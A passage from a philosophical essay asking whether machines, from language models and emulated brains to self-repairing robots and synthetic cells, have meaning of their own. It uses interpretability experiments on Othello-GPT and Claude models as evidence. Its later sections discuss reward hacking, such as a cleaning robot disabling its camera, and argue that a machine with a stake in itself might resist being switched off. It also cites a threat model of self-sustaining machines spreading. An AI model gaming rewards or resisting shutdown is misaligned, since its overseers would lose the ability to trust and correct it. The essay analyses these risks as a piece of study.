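The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed a *mechanistic* account of computation to avoid this problem. On his account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of processing certain physical states by a rule. The rule must depend on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. The stone has no parts with this function. A mechanism can compute without anyone interpreting its states, but a laptop still depends on its users in one respect, since it presumably has its function because of what it does for people.

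Kanai and Ma rely instead on what would happen if someone interfered with the system. They describe a device with two memory cells, *x* and *y*, and an input, *u*. At each step the new *x* is the old *y*, and the new *y* is 1 if the old *x* and *u* differ and 0 if they are the same. If *y* is 1, the next *x* will be 1, but if an engineer first forces *y* to 0, the next *x* will be 0. The labels on the stone can't be used to predict the effect of such a change, because they only record what happened in three particular minutes. The test also excludes Ned Block's machine with its enormous list of replies. A table could store the right output for every series of inputs, but no part of it would do what *y* does.

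How the switching is interpreted still depends on the observer. As with Müller's exclusive-or gate, people can read the same switching as a step in logic or as part of an addition. But the pattern of voltages is the same under both interpretations and exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that the mechanistic account doesn't go far enough, because someone still has to choose which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends and how its states correspond to those of a computation, and the physical facts don't settle these choices. This may be true of some details, but the argument also creates a problem for theories based on life. Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint, for example, requires a biologist to choose a process and a time scale. If the need for such choices makes computation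 merely a description, closure of constraints would seem to be merely a description too. If closure is real because the choices have to fit how the organism actually behaves, a computationalist can say the same about the memory cells.

Lerchner thinks that every computation needs a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who sorts continuous physical changes into a finite alphabet. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in a circuit, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. But the next transistor may respond to both voltages in the same way whether or not anyone observes it. Lerchner accepts that circuits settle into stable states by themselves, and insists only that turning those states into symbols with meanings takes a mapmaker. A computationalist can largely agree, because on Kanai and Ma's account computation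 requires only the stable states and the ways they lead to one another. The meanings can come from causal links rather than from a mapmaker.

### An emulated brain

The patient described earlier, who can't move, looks out of the window and thinks that it is raining. Suppose engineers scan her brain and run a program that calculates what each of her neurons would do next. They place a camera at the window and feed its signals to the program in the form her eyes would have used. When it rains, the program goes through the same pattern of steps as her brain and outputs "It's raining" through a loudspeaker.

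The emulation doesn't digest food or release hormones into anyone's blood. But if it multiplies 7 by 13 the way the patient would, it has really done the multiplication. On a causal theory, it may also be thinking about rain, because rain causes its states through the camera. If the engineers replaced the camera with a simulated garden, the emulation's states would no longer have the right links to the weather outside, but they might be about the simulated rain instead.

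Lerchner objects that neurons don't only send electrical signals, but are living cells that take part in the chemistry of the whole body. He compares them with the heart, which releases hormones as well as pumping blood, so patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle health problems. The comparison shows that it is easy to leave out something important. If hormones affect how the patient's neurons fire, an emulation that ignores them will eventually behave differently from her. Engineers could include those effects in the program, though not the metabolism itself, and the heart example doesn't show that her thoughts need metabolism.

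Lerchner argues against a thought experiment by David Chalmers in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way. Chalmers finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade while everything they said and did stayed the same. Lerchner answers that each replacement removes some of the metabolism that experience requires. But Chalmers would not accept that experience requires metabolism, so Lerchner is assuming the point in dispute.

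In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a less sweeping position, biological naturalism, arguing that consciousness may depend on the processes that keep an organism alive. Lerchner regards this as an empirical claim and wants to show instead that computational accounts make a logical mistake. If Seth is right, the emulated patient might feel nothing when she says that it is raining. She could still believe that it is raining, unless beliefs require consciousness.

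### A simulated autogen

The simulation objection is stronger against a simulated autogen. In the earlier calculation, a damaged autogen with ten molecules of each catalyst made enough new ones in four minutes to close its shell. If a computer ran this calculation, the catalysts would be numbers in its memory. Mossio and colleagues explain, following Rosen, that a simulation turns efficient causes into material ones. A real catalyst speeds up a reaction, whereas the processor reads, changes and writes back the number that represents it.

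As with the Autogenic Automaton, the computer keeps running whether or not the simulated shell closes. If the repair fails, the processor eventually replaces a ten in memory with a zero, and the memory stores either number equally well. On Deacon's account, the computer therefore has no purpose of its own.

Kanai and Ma would ask which causal relations are meant. Simulated water can make a simulated body float, though it doesn't wet the computer, and a simulated shell can keep simulated catalysts together. These relations are real, since changing the numbers for the shell would change the later numbers for the catalysts. That is enough for a computationalist who cares only about the pattern of causes, but not for Deacon, because the numbers do nothing to maintain the flow of energy that keeps them in existence.

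Bittorio, a much simpler program, raises the same issue. It is a simulated ring of cells that Francisco Varela and his colleagues used to illustrate autonomy. The ring settles into a pattern, and some sequences of outside events switch it to another pattern while others leave it unchanged. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that Bittorio responds selectively to its surroundings and has a closed organisation, yet Varela and his colleagues thought it obviously had no meaningful experience. Selective responses and closed organisation are therefore easy to compute, and anyone who thinks Bittorio lacks something has to look for it elsewhere.

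Suppose an engineer wires the computer to switch off unless the simulated shell closes within ten minutes. The computer's survival would then depend on the simulated repair, but only because the engineer added the switch. The autogen's shell, by contrast, keeps its catalysts together because of what it is made of, and the autogen itself makes more of that material. To get closer to this, the engineer could let the program control real tools that replaced the computer's worn-out parts and kept it supplied with power. The program would then be part of a machine that did physical work to maintain itself, and its origin as a simulation would no longer matter to Deacon's argument.

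## What present AI systems show

Most of the machines discussed in this debate are imaginary, but researchers can also examine real ones. They can read every number inside a neural network while it runs, change some of them and see what the network does next. Such experiments can reveal whether a network has inner states that function as representations, but whether those states have content of their own is a further question.

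### Three tests for a representation

Engineers often call any pattern of activity inside a network a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word more strictly. She takes three tests from the philosophy of cognitive science for whether a pattern of activity represents some property of the input:

1. The pattern carries information about the property.
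2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. The pattern can misrepresent the property.

Researchers test whether a network's activity carries information about a property by training a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts the property from the activity. Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children" with either "is" or "are". If a probe can predict from the activity whether the subject is singular, even for sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity carries that information. But the model may not use it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can carry a lot of information about something without having any state that represents it.

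Testing for use therefore requires an intervention. Researchers change the activity so that the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. If the probe originally gave "singular" a probability of 99%, its uncertainty rises from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit when it can only guess. A model that relied on the information should now also divide its probability more evenly between "is" and "are". If it instead gives "was" a high probability, the researchers probably damaged something else. Harding adds that nobody knows exactly how the later parts of a network use the activity of the earlier parts. A perfect experiment would have to reduce every plausible probe to guessing, and real experiments only approximate this.

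In the third test, researchers examine the system's errors. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could then change the model's activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model now accepts the sentence, this supports the explanation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this test, arguing that a representation can be identified without it. That may be enough for engineering purposes, but philosophers disagree about machines largely because they disagree about what makes error possible.

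### A model of a board game

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of moves such as "E3", and the training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board.

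After training, the model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have done this by memorising the games, because when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

A probe could then read from the model's activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, which changes the set of legal moves. This cut the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged by the rules for the changed board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even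 for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello model's representation of the board is simpler to decode when discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. With these labels, a much simpler probe was up to 99.6% accurate, and the researchers could flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a single vector at each layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised version of the test.

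However, Nanda and colleagues noticed that late in a game the Othello model often computes the legal moves before the whole board, so it seems to have more than one method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how models extrapolate from a small amount of new information. Models trained on Othello tended to extrapolate according to which next moves were legal. Such a model might treat two quite different boards alike because they allow the same moves, even if a probe could tell the boards apart.

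It is also unclear what Othello-GPT's states would be about. A computer generated the 20 million games, so no real discs or boards caused the lists of moves. A causal theorist can't say that the states refer to discs, though they might be about positions in an abstract game. The experiment shows that training on prediction can produce inner states that carry information and guide the model's behavior, but not that those states refer to anything in the outside world.

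### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out similar experiments on much larger models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models process text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, *h*, for every token. The researchers measured how a small change to *h* would affect the corresponding list in the final layer, *h*′, from which the model's next word follows. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

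*J* = E[∂*h*′/∂*h*]

For each word in the model's vocabulary, *J* gives a direction, and changing *h* in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. This method, which Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens, can identify a word that the model uses to reach an answer but never outputs.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" didn't appear in the prompt or the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of *h* in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of *h* unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

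Across 50 factual questions that needed an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new middle step in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step had its effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers did, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps work only because the "ant" direction already contains a little of "6".

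The researchers also checked whether one representation could serve several purposes. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps with months, animals and numbers. The answer changed appropriately in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in a way that the lens misses. The lens can pick out only concepts that correspond to a single token.

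Another experiment shows why Harding was right to separate information from use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model reported that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens detected the language's name about equally often in every task, although the swap affected only some tasks.

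Harding's tests allow for this because they apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to tasks makes the claims less general. This is a real drawback, but here the more general claim that the activity represents Spanish would leave out the fact that the model can write Spanish without using that activity.

These results also bear on whether a model's activity is about cats or only about the word "cat". Fodor's test would suggest that activity that depended on one word was about that word. But a description of an animal that spins webs produced activity for "spider", and a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small" produced activity for the English word "big". Different texts can therefore cause the same state, much as a whinny and a smell of stables can both make a person think of a horse. Fodor could still ask whether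 the state is about spiders or about what people write about spiders. That question is easier to answer for models that also take in images, because spiders can then cause the same state through pictures as well as text.

Defenders of a computational account can draw a fairly strong conclusion from these findings, that some states inside the models carry information and combine with other information to produce answers. When researchers alter those states to carry false information, the models give wrong answers. Conceptual-role theorists therefore have evidence that the states take part in something like inference, and causal theorists have evidence of the varied links their theory requires. Neither group has evidence that the models are conscious, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

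### Why this does not move a constraint account

Deacon and the closure theorists could accept all these results, because a thermostat can pass the same three tests. Its sensor carries information about the temperature, the device uses that information to control the heating, and if a faulty sensor switches the heating on in a warm room, correcting the sensor solves the problem. But heating a warm room counts as a failure only because the owner wanted the room to be comfortable.

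For her tests, Harding explicitly stipulates the task and the measure of success so that she can set aside the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Passing the tests therefore can't answer that question.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a simpler example, a small network with an inner state that might represent whether two faces have the same expression. If the state indicates "same" when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong answer, we can naturally say that the state misrepresents the faces, provided that the inputs stand for faces. If someone fed the same network measurements of coins, the same state would indicate whether two coins matched. Like the vending machine in Panama, the network would work as before, but its users would have changed what counted as a mistake.

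A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises a related objection to accounts of representation based on mutual information. A state that misrepresents is supposed to be wrong by the system's own standards, but a language model that predicts the next token well makes no mistake by those standards.

This objection is weak in the case of the swapped spider. Someone who wrote that sentence would probably have finished it with "eight", so the model's answer of 6 is bad even as a prediction. The objection is stronger where most writers share a false belief, because a model that repeats the belief predicts the text correctly but says something false. Training on feedback may supply a better standard, as the paper on vector grounding argues, but a constraint theorist would say that whether the model meets this standard matters only to the people who set it.

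Both sides of this disagreement expect the same results from swap experiments, so no such experiment could settle it. The experiments do rule out a cruder objection, that a language model only combines words by their surface statistics and has no internal state corresponding to what a question is about. Critics who relied on that objection now need an argument about stakes or self-maintenance.

### A forecast about ability

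Some critics have also predicted what AI systems will be unable to do. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms might outdo people at specific tasks but would not surpass them in general intelligence. He listed seven abilities that general intelligence requires and said algorithms could handle three of them: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four were using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. Jaeger thought there had been very little progress on these four in 70 years and saw no realistic prospect of change.

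The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a partial test because it puts systems in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%, although people could solve every environment.

If an AI system solved most of these environments, that would count against Jaeger's expectation that algorithms would make no real progress in coping with unfamiliar situations. It wouldn't refute his whole forecast, since a system can do well on one benchmark without surpassing people in general. He could also answer that each environment is still a small world, because its designers decided which moves are possible and what counts as success, even if the system has to discover both.

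That answer makes the forecast harder to test. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen noticed a puddle spreading towards an electric socket and mopped it up without instructions. If this would count as dealing with an ill-defined situation, a machine could prove Jaeger's prediction wrong. If it wouldn't count because engineers had originally given the robot its goals, no performance could count. The claim would then be about what it takes for a goal to belong to a system, and Jaeger would have to defend it by argument.

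Likewise, a system's score on such a benchmark wouldn't show whether its states have content of their own. A frog would presumably score zero, yet many philosophers think its states are about something. Improved performance can therefore refute some predictions by people who hold life-based accounts, but it has no bearing on the claim that meaning depends on self-maintenance.

### Gaming the reward

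Investigators often explain what an AI agent did by its aims. This shows that such explanations are useful, as one would expect from Dennett's intentional stance, but leaves open whether the aims are the agent's own. A prediction in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) might help answer that question. Kiefer ties motivation to the physics of living things, and argues that because simulated agents have no motivation of their own, we should expect problems such as *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

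Kiefer gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets a reward when its sensors register no mess. The robot may learn to switch off its camera or avoid looking at messy rooms. He also suggests that a powerful text predictor could in theory learn to arrange to receive easily predictable text, or to edit the part of its memory that records its errors.

Other theories predict reward hacking too, which weakens it as evidence for any one of them. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every minute in which it registers no mess. If cleaning the room takes ten minutes, the robot can earn 50 points in an hour by cleaning and then resting, or 60 by switching off its camera at once. Any process that favours higher scores will tend to favour the second plan, whatever the robot is made of. Kiefer discusses a similar definition of reward hacking, on which the system maximises a stand-in for what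 its designers wanted. Fodor could say that the robot knows the room is dirty, a teleosemanticist that training gave it states about what its camera registers, and Deacon that nothing was ever at stake for it.

Creatures with motivation of their own also game rewards. A salesman paid by the call may make dozens of short, useless calls, and people take painkillers for toothache and put off seeing a dentist. Kiefer could reply that the patient also cares about the tooth and will probably see a dentist eventually, whereas only its score can bring the robot back to cleaning. That reply suggests a more distinctive prediction, that agents with motivation of their own would game a badly designed reward less than equally capable agents without it.

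To test that prediction, researchers would need both kinds of agent and a way to tell them apart that didn't depend on how much they gamed their rewards. On Kiefer's view, no digital simulation could be the motivated agent, so researchers would have to build something quite different or compare machines with animals, which differ from machines in many other ways. Even if the motivated agent gamed its reward less, a computationalist could suggest that it did so only because it had more goals to balance, and that a program could have those too.

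## Which artificial systems would qualify on each view?

If Kiefer is right, nobody can build a motivated agent as a digital simulation, but someone might build one another way. An artificial system is one that people made, and it need not work by computation. A chemist who mixed the right molecules and got a working autogen, for example, would have made an artificial system that ran no program. Deacon thinks that many different molecules could form an autogen, so he could deny meaning to every program and still accept that this autogen had a purpose.

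### A checklist

Deacon and the closure theorists would look for roughly four things in a candidate:

- It produces at least some of the constraints it depends on.
- It does physical work that preserves those constraints.
- It can fail, and would then lose its organisation.
- It regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to how well it is doing.

Self-maintenance theorists differ in how much weight they give to the production of constraints and to regulation. Closure theorists start from the production of constraints, and Bich later added regulation. Deacon and García-Valdecasas hold that two linked self-organising processes that support and limit each other are enough for a minimal purpose. On their view, even the simplest autogen, a system of this kind, has such a purpose, although it regulates very little.

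None of the listed conditions requires a system to be carbon-based or to have evolved. A system that met them all would have something at stake, but the case of the patient who couldn't move showed that this doesn't determine what its states are about.

### Robots that look after themselves

Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals these are. They propose robots that aim above all to preserve themselves, through a process like homeostasis, which keeps an organism's body within limits compatible with life. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, describes such a robot as able to sense danger to its own existence. Man and Damasio think the robot might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would give it a source of motivation.

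Suppose a delivery robot has a motor that burns out at 90 degrees. When the motor reaches 80, the robot stops in the shade, even though its owner is waiting for a parcel. The robot can fail, and it regulates its behavior accordingly. Unlike a thermostat's set temperature, the motor's limit doesn't depend on anyone's comfort. But resting only slows the wear on the motor, and a factory has to make a new one if it burns out, so the robot protects its constraints without producing them.

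*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that can replace their parts. They are built from Truss Links, battery-powered bars that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. In one demonstration, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a slope by more than 66.5%. In another demonstration, a robot of this kind found a spare link and used it to replace a "dead" one.

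Wyder and colleagues count a process as robot metabolism if the robot grows by its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy and robot parts. This condition is much weaker than the closure theorists'. A cell makes enzymes out of simpler molecules, whereas these robots need finished links, each containing over $200 of materials. The links also didn't charge their own batteries, and a person at a keyboard controlled every physical experiment.

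The assembly itself is weak evidence of purpose. In 44.3% of 2,000 simulations by Wyder and colleagues, links given random commands formed the flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron, though none formed a tetrahedron within the 20 minutes allowed. To meet the checklist, a robot would have to make new links from raw materials, find its own energy, and do both because it would otherwise break down. Deacon's theory doesn't rule out such a robot, though he would also ask whether its processes limited one another as the autogen's do.

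### An agent that pays its own way

An AI agent might keep itself running by earning money. Suppose one earns £50 a day translating documents and pays £40 a day for its server. If it falls behind on payments, the hosting company will delete it. When work is scarce, the agent lowers its prices and moves to a cheaper server. It can fail, it regulates its exchanges with its customers, and its work pays for the electricity and hardware it needs.

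Buying what other people produce doesn't by itself disqualify the agent, since most people buy their food from farmers too. But a person's own body turns bread into muscle and blood, while the agent's payment only gives the company a reason to replace a worn-out disk. One could treat the agent and the company as a single system, but the dependence is mostly one-way, because the company would manage well without this customer.

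Engineers could also save the agent, switch it off for a year and start it again. For Di Paolo, that would show that it isn't precarious. Deacon can't use this argument, because a sealed autogen can also stay inactive for a year. He has to point out instead that the agent's activity doesn't rebuild the structures that carry it out.

On a causal theory, an artificial agent's record that it has £300 left may be about its bank balance whether or not it needs the money to survive.

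### Cells by design

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The resulting cell meets all the criteria, but perhaps only because the researchers started with a living cell. A cell assembled from purified molecules would be a better test. If it built its own membrane and enzymes, took in food and slowed down when food was scarce, Deacon and the closure theorists would have no reason to exclude it.

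*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) describes several systems that fall between organism and machine. Xenobots, for example, are tiny biological machines that researchers make from frog cells, in shapes not found in frogs. They heal themselves, break down proteins, and can live for months if nutrients are available. Because they are alive, they also seem to meet the checklist.

Researchers have also grown neurons in a dish and taught them to play the video game *Pong*. The neurons are living cells that continually rebuild themselves, so their survival is at stake. But if the researchers feed the cells whether or not they hit the ball, the cells' responses to the ball make no difference to their survival.

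If the researchers gave the neurons sugar only after a hit, Deacon would have more reason to say that their activity was about the ball. The neurons would use the sugar to rebuild themselves, unlike the computer that the engineer wired to switch off unless its simulated autogen recovered. The researchers would have created the connection between hits and sugar artificially, but an experimenter does the same when a rat gets food for pressing a lever, and the rat's hunger is still its own.

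### Mortal computation

Ororbia and Friston call these systems *mortal computers*, a term based on an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. An ordinary program is "immortal" because people can copy it to another machine and run it there. In mortal computation, what the system has learned can't be separated from its hardware. For example, two analogue chips of the same design may have slightly different components. A network trained on one chip comes to rely on that chip's quirks, so its settings give the wrong answers on the other, and what it learned is lost when the first chip breaks.

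The main practical attraction is that such hardware could use far less energy. Physics sets a minimum for the heat that a computer gives off when it erases one bit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Conventional computers use far more, partly because they keep moving data between memory and processor. According to Ororbia and Friston, moving the data takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. A mortal computer could save most of that energy by computing where the data is stored.

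Being mortal in Hinton's sense isn't enough to meet the checklist, because a chip can lose everything it has learned when it is damaged and yet do nothing to prevent the damage. Ororbia and Friston therefore also require a mortal computer to have a boundary through which it senses and acts, a model of its surroundings, and variables that it must keep within limits to persist. They distinguish *homeostatic* machines, which only keep these variables within limits, from *allostatic* ones, which can also adjust the limits as circumstances change, and *autopoietic* ones, which repair and reproduce themselves. Only the autopoietic machines come close to what closure theorists mean by an organism.

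One example is the homeostat, a machine that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the mid-twentieth century. When one of its variables went out of range, it changed its switch settings until the variable was back in range. It could adapt to some physical damage, but it didn't make new switches.

The cybernetician Gordon Pask built another example, a dish of acid solution in which an electric current made iron threads grow between platinum electrodes. The threads carried the current, and any thread without current dissolved. With suitable rewards, the network grew structures that worked as sensors. Ororbia and Friston offer it as a hint of what an autopoietic machine might look like. It fits the checklist better than the homeostat does, because the threads directed the current that preserved them. But they did nothing to secure the supply of current, so Deacon could compare them to convection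 cells.

### Can anything digital want something?

Kiefer uses mortal computation to explain motivation. He thinks belief-like states are easy to build, because any lasting trace can carry information if something can decode it. Desires are harder to build because they have to generate action from within. He argues that random fluctuations in the parts of a living thing contribute to what the whole does, within limits set by its structure. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations, because one large enough to change a symbol would be a fault.

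He compares the knowledge in a digital computer to a sign made of flaming letters. Someone else arranged the flames to spell the message, and electric bulbs would work just as well. He concludes that a system has motivation of its own if and only if its thermodynamics directly carries out its thinking.

For this reason, Kiefer doesn't think it is enough to write a homeostatic goal into a program. The program may heavily penalise a flat battery, but the penalty affects the agent's behaviour only through rules that the agent has no motive to change. People, by contrast, can change quite deep habits and fears, and sometimes set out to.

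This plausibly explains why living things might be more flexible than programs, but it doesn't show that wanting depends on fluctuations. A thirsty man presumably wouldn't want water any less if his neurons were slightly less noisy. Kiefer could answer that without such variability, the man could never come to want anything beyond his fixed drives. But that would make noise a source of new desires without explaining what makes his existing ones desires.

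If Kiefer is right, a digital computer may have something like beliefs without having any desires. Deacon's view is that both require a self with something at stake, which would mean a digital computer can have neither.

### Chips that use thermal noise

Some experimental chips use the random motion that heat causes instead of suppressing it. In a simple design, the chip settles into a balance in which the probability of each state *x* depends on its energy:

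*p*(*x*) ∝ *e*^(−*E*(*x*)/*kT*)

Suppose engineers give such a chip two states, "rain" and "dry", and make the energy of "dry" higher by *kT* ln 3. The chip will then be in the "rain" state three times as often as the "dry" state, or 75% of the time. An ordinary computer would store the number 0.75 and calculate random-looking digits to match it. The noisy chip represents a 75% probability of rain by having a 75% probability of being in the "rain" state.

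Kiefer thinks that chips of this kind achieve, on a small scale, the connection between physics and thought that motivation requires. On Deacon's account, they seem no better qualified than other computers. The chip settles into equilibrium much as sugar spreads evenly through tea, which makes this a terminal process. The engineers determined where it would end by setting the energies. The chip lasts just as long whether its forecast is right or wrong. All warm objects fluctuate, so using heat to compute doesn't give a chip anything at stake. To have something at stake, its fluctuations would have to help it rebuild itself or keep it supplied with energy.

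Using a noisy circuit to pick a language model's tokens would not bring the model much closer to mortal computation either. Kiefer mentions a suggestion that hardware randomness would be a first step, but adds that in living agents variability is present throughout the system.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether each system would have states with content of its own on each view. An asterisk marks a verdict that defenders of the view have published. The other verdicts are inferences from their theories. The self-repairing machine is the Truss Link robot as Wyder and colleagues built it. The synthetic cell is the one assembled from purified molecules, and the emulated brain has a camera at the window.

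| System | Computational | Historical function | Deacon | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Disputed. Cappelen and Dever say yes*; Fodor's test leaves doubt about what its states refer to | Yes, if feedback selected states for tracking facts* (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | No. People supply the meaning* | No. Its answers don't maintain its weights |
| Language-model agent | Stronger case. Tools link its states to files and results | Yes, if training rewarded results in the world | No. Its users or owners have the stake | No. It may restore its files but not its hardware |
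| Homeostatic robot | Yes, if its states have the right links and roles | Yes, if learning selected those states | No. It guards its parts but doesn't make them | No. It regulates constraints that a factory produced |
| Self-repairing machine | No. A person does the sensing and deciding | No. No selection gave it states that track anything | No. It needs ready-made parts and charged batteries | No. It replaces links but can't produce them |
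| Synthetic cell | Not just by being alive. It would need states with the right links and roles | Not at first. Selection would have to act on its descendants | Yes, in a minimal way, if it uses signs of food to maintain itself | It would have goals, but content needs a further argument |
| Emulated brain | Yes. It has the patient's organisation, and rain affects it through the camera | Probably, if it inherits the history of the brain it copies | No. It does no work to maintain itself | No. Its simulated constraints don't rebuild the computer |

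The last two rows are almost opposites. On the constraint views, the emulated brain has no thoughts even though it can discuss the weather, while a cell that does little more than feed itself has at least the beginnings of meaning. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to prefer a computational account. Constraint theorists can reply that the cell's meaning is very simple, and that the emulation seems thoughtful only because it copies someone who was.

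### Meaning and interests

On a computational account, a machine could know a great deal without anything being good or bad for it. On the constraint views, meaning requires something at stake, so a machine with meaning of its own would also have interests. *Goals Go All the Way Down*, a blog post about a conversation between Deacon and the biologist Michael Levin, reports that Deacon insisted norms become meaningful only when someone or something benefits or suffers, whereas Levin thought that any system capable of error already has norms.

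Such a machine would not necessarily deserve moral concern. The autogen, for example, has no subjectivity. But giving an advanced machine meaning in this way would also give it a reason to resist being switched off. Ororbia and Friston acknowledge that, on some views, a successful mortal computer would have moral status.

Kiefer worries about both kinds of machine. He thinks the most serious immediate danger is that people will trust systems that only appear to be coherent agents, whose good behaviour may therefore not carry over to new situations. Machines with real motivation might be self-interested, but he finds this problem more manageable because only something that can value things can be taught values. He also denies that agents must want to preserve themselves at any cost. Even so, he advises great caution about creating complex synthetic life. He accepts that a capacity for values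 doesn't guarantee good ones, since on his account even plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, worries more about machines that maintain themselves, even unintelligent ones. Bacteria and zebra mussels spread and do enormous damage without much intelligence, and he thinks machines that found their own energy and made their own replacements could do the same. He proposes engineering standards that would restrict machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings. He also suggests auditing the energy use of digital systems to detect any agency that emerges by accident, and preparing containment plans that draw on epidemic control.

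These proposals are easier to enforce because inspectors can measure energy more easily than motives, but how a system gets its energy is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. A solar-powered calculator takes energy directly from its surroundings and is harmless. The translating agent instead buys its electricity from a company, and an audit might find nothing unusual about its server.
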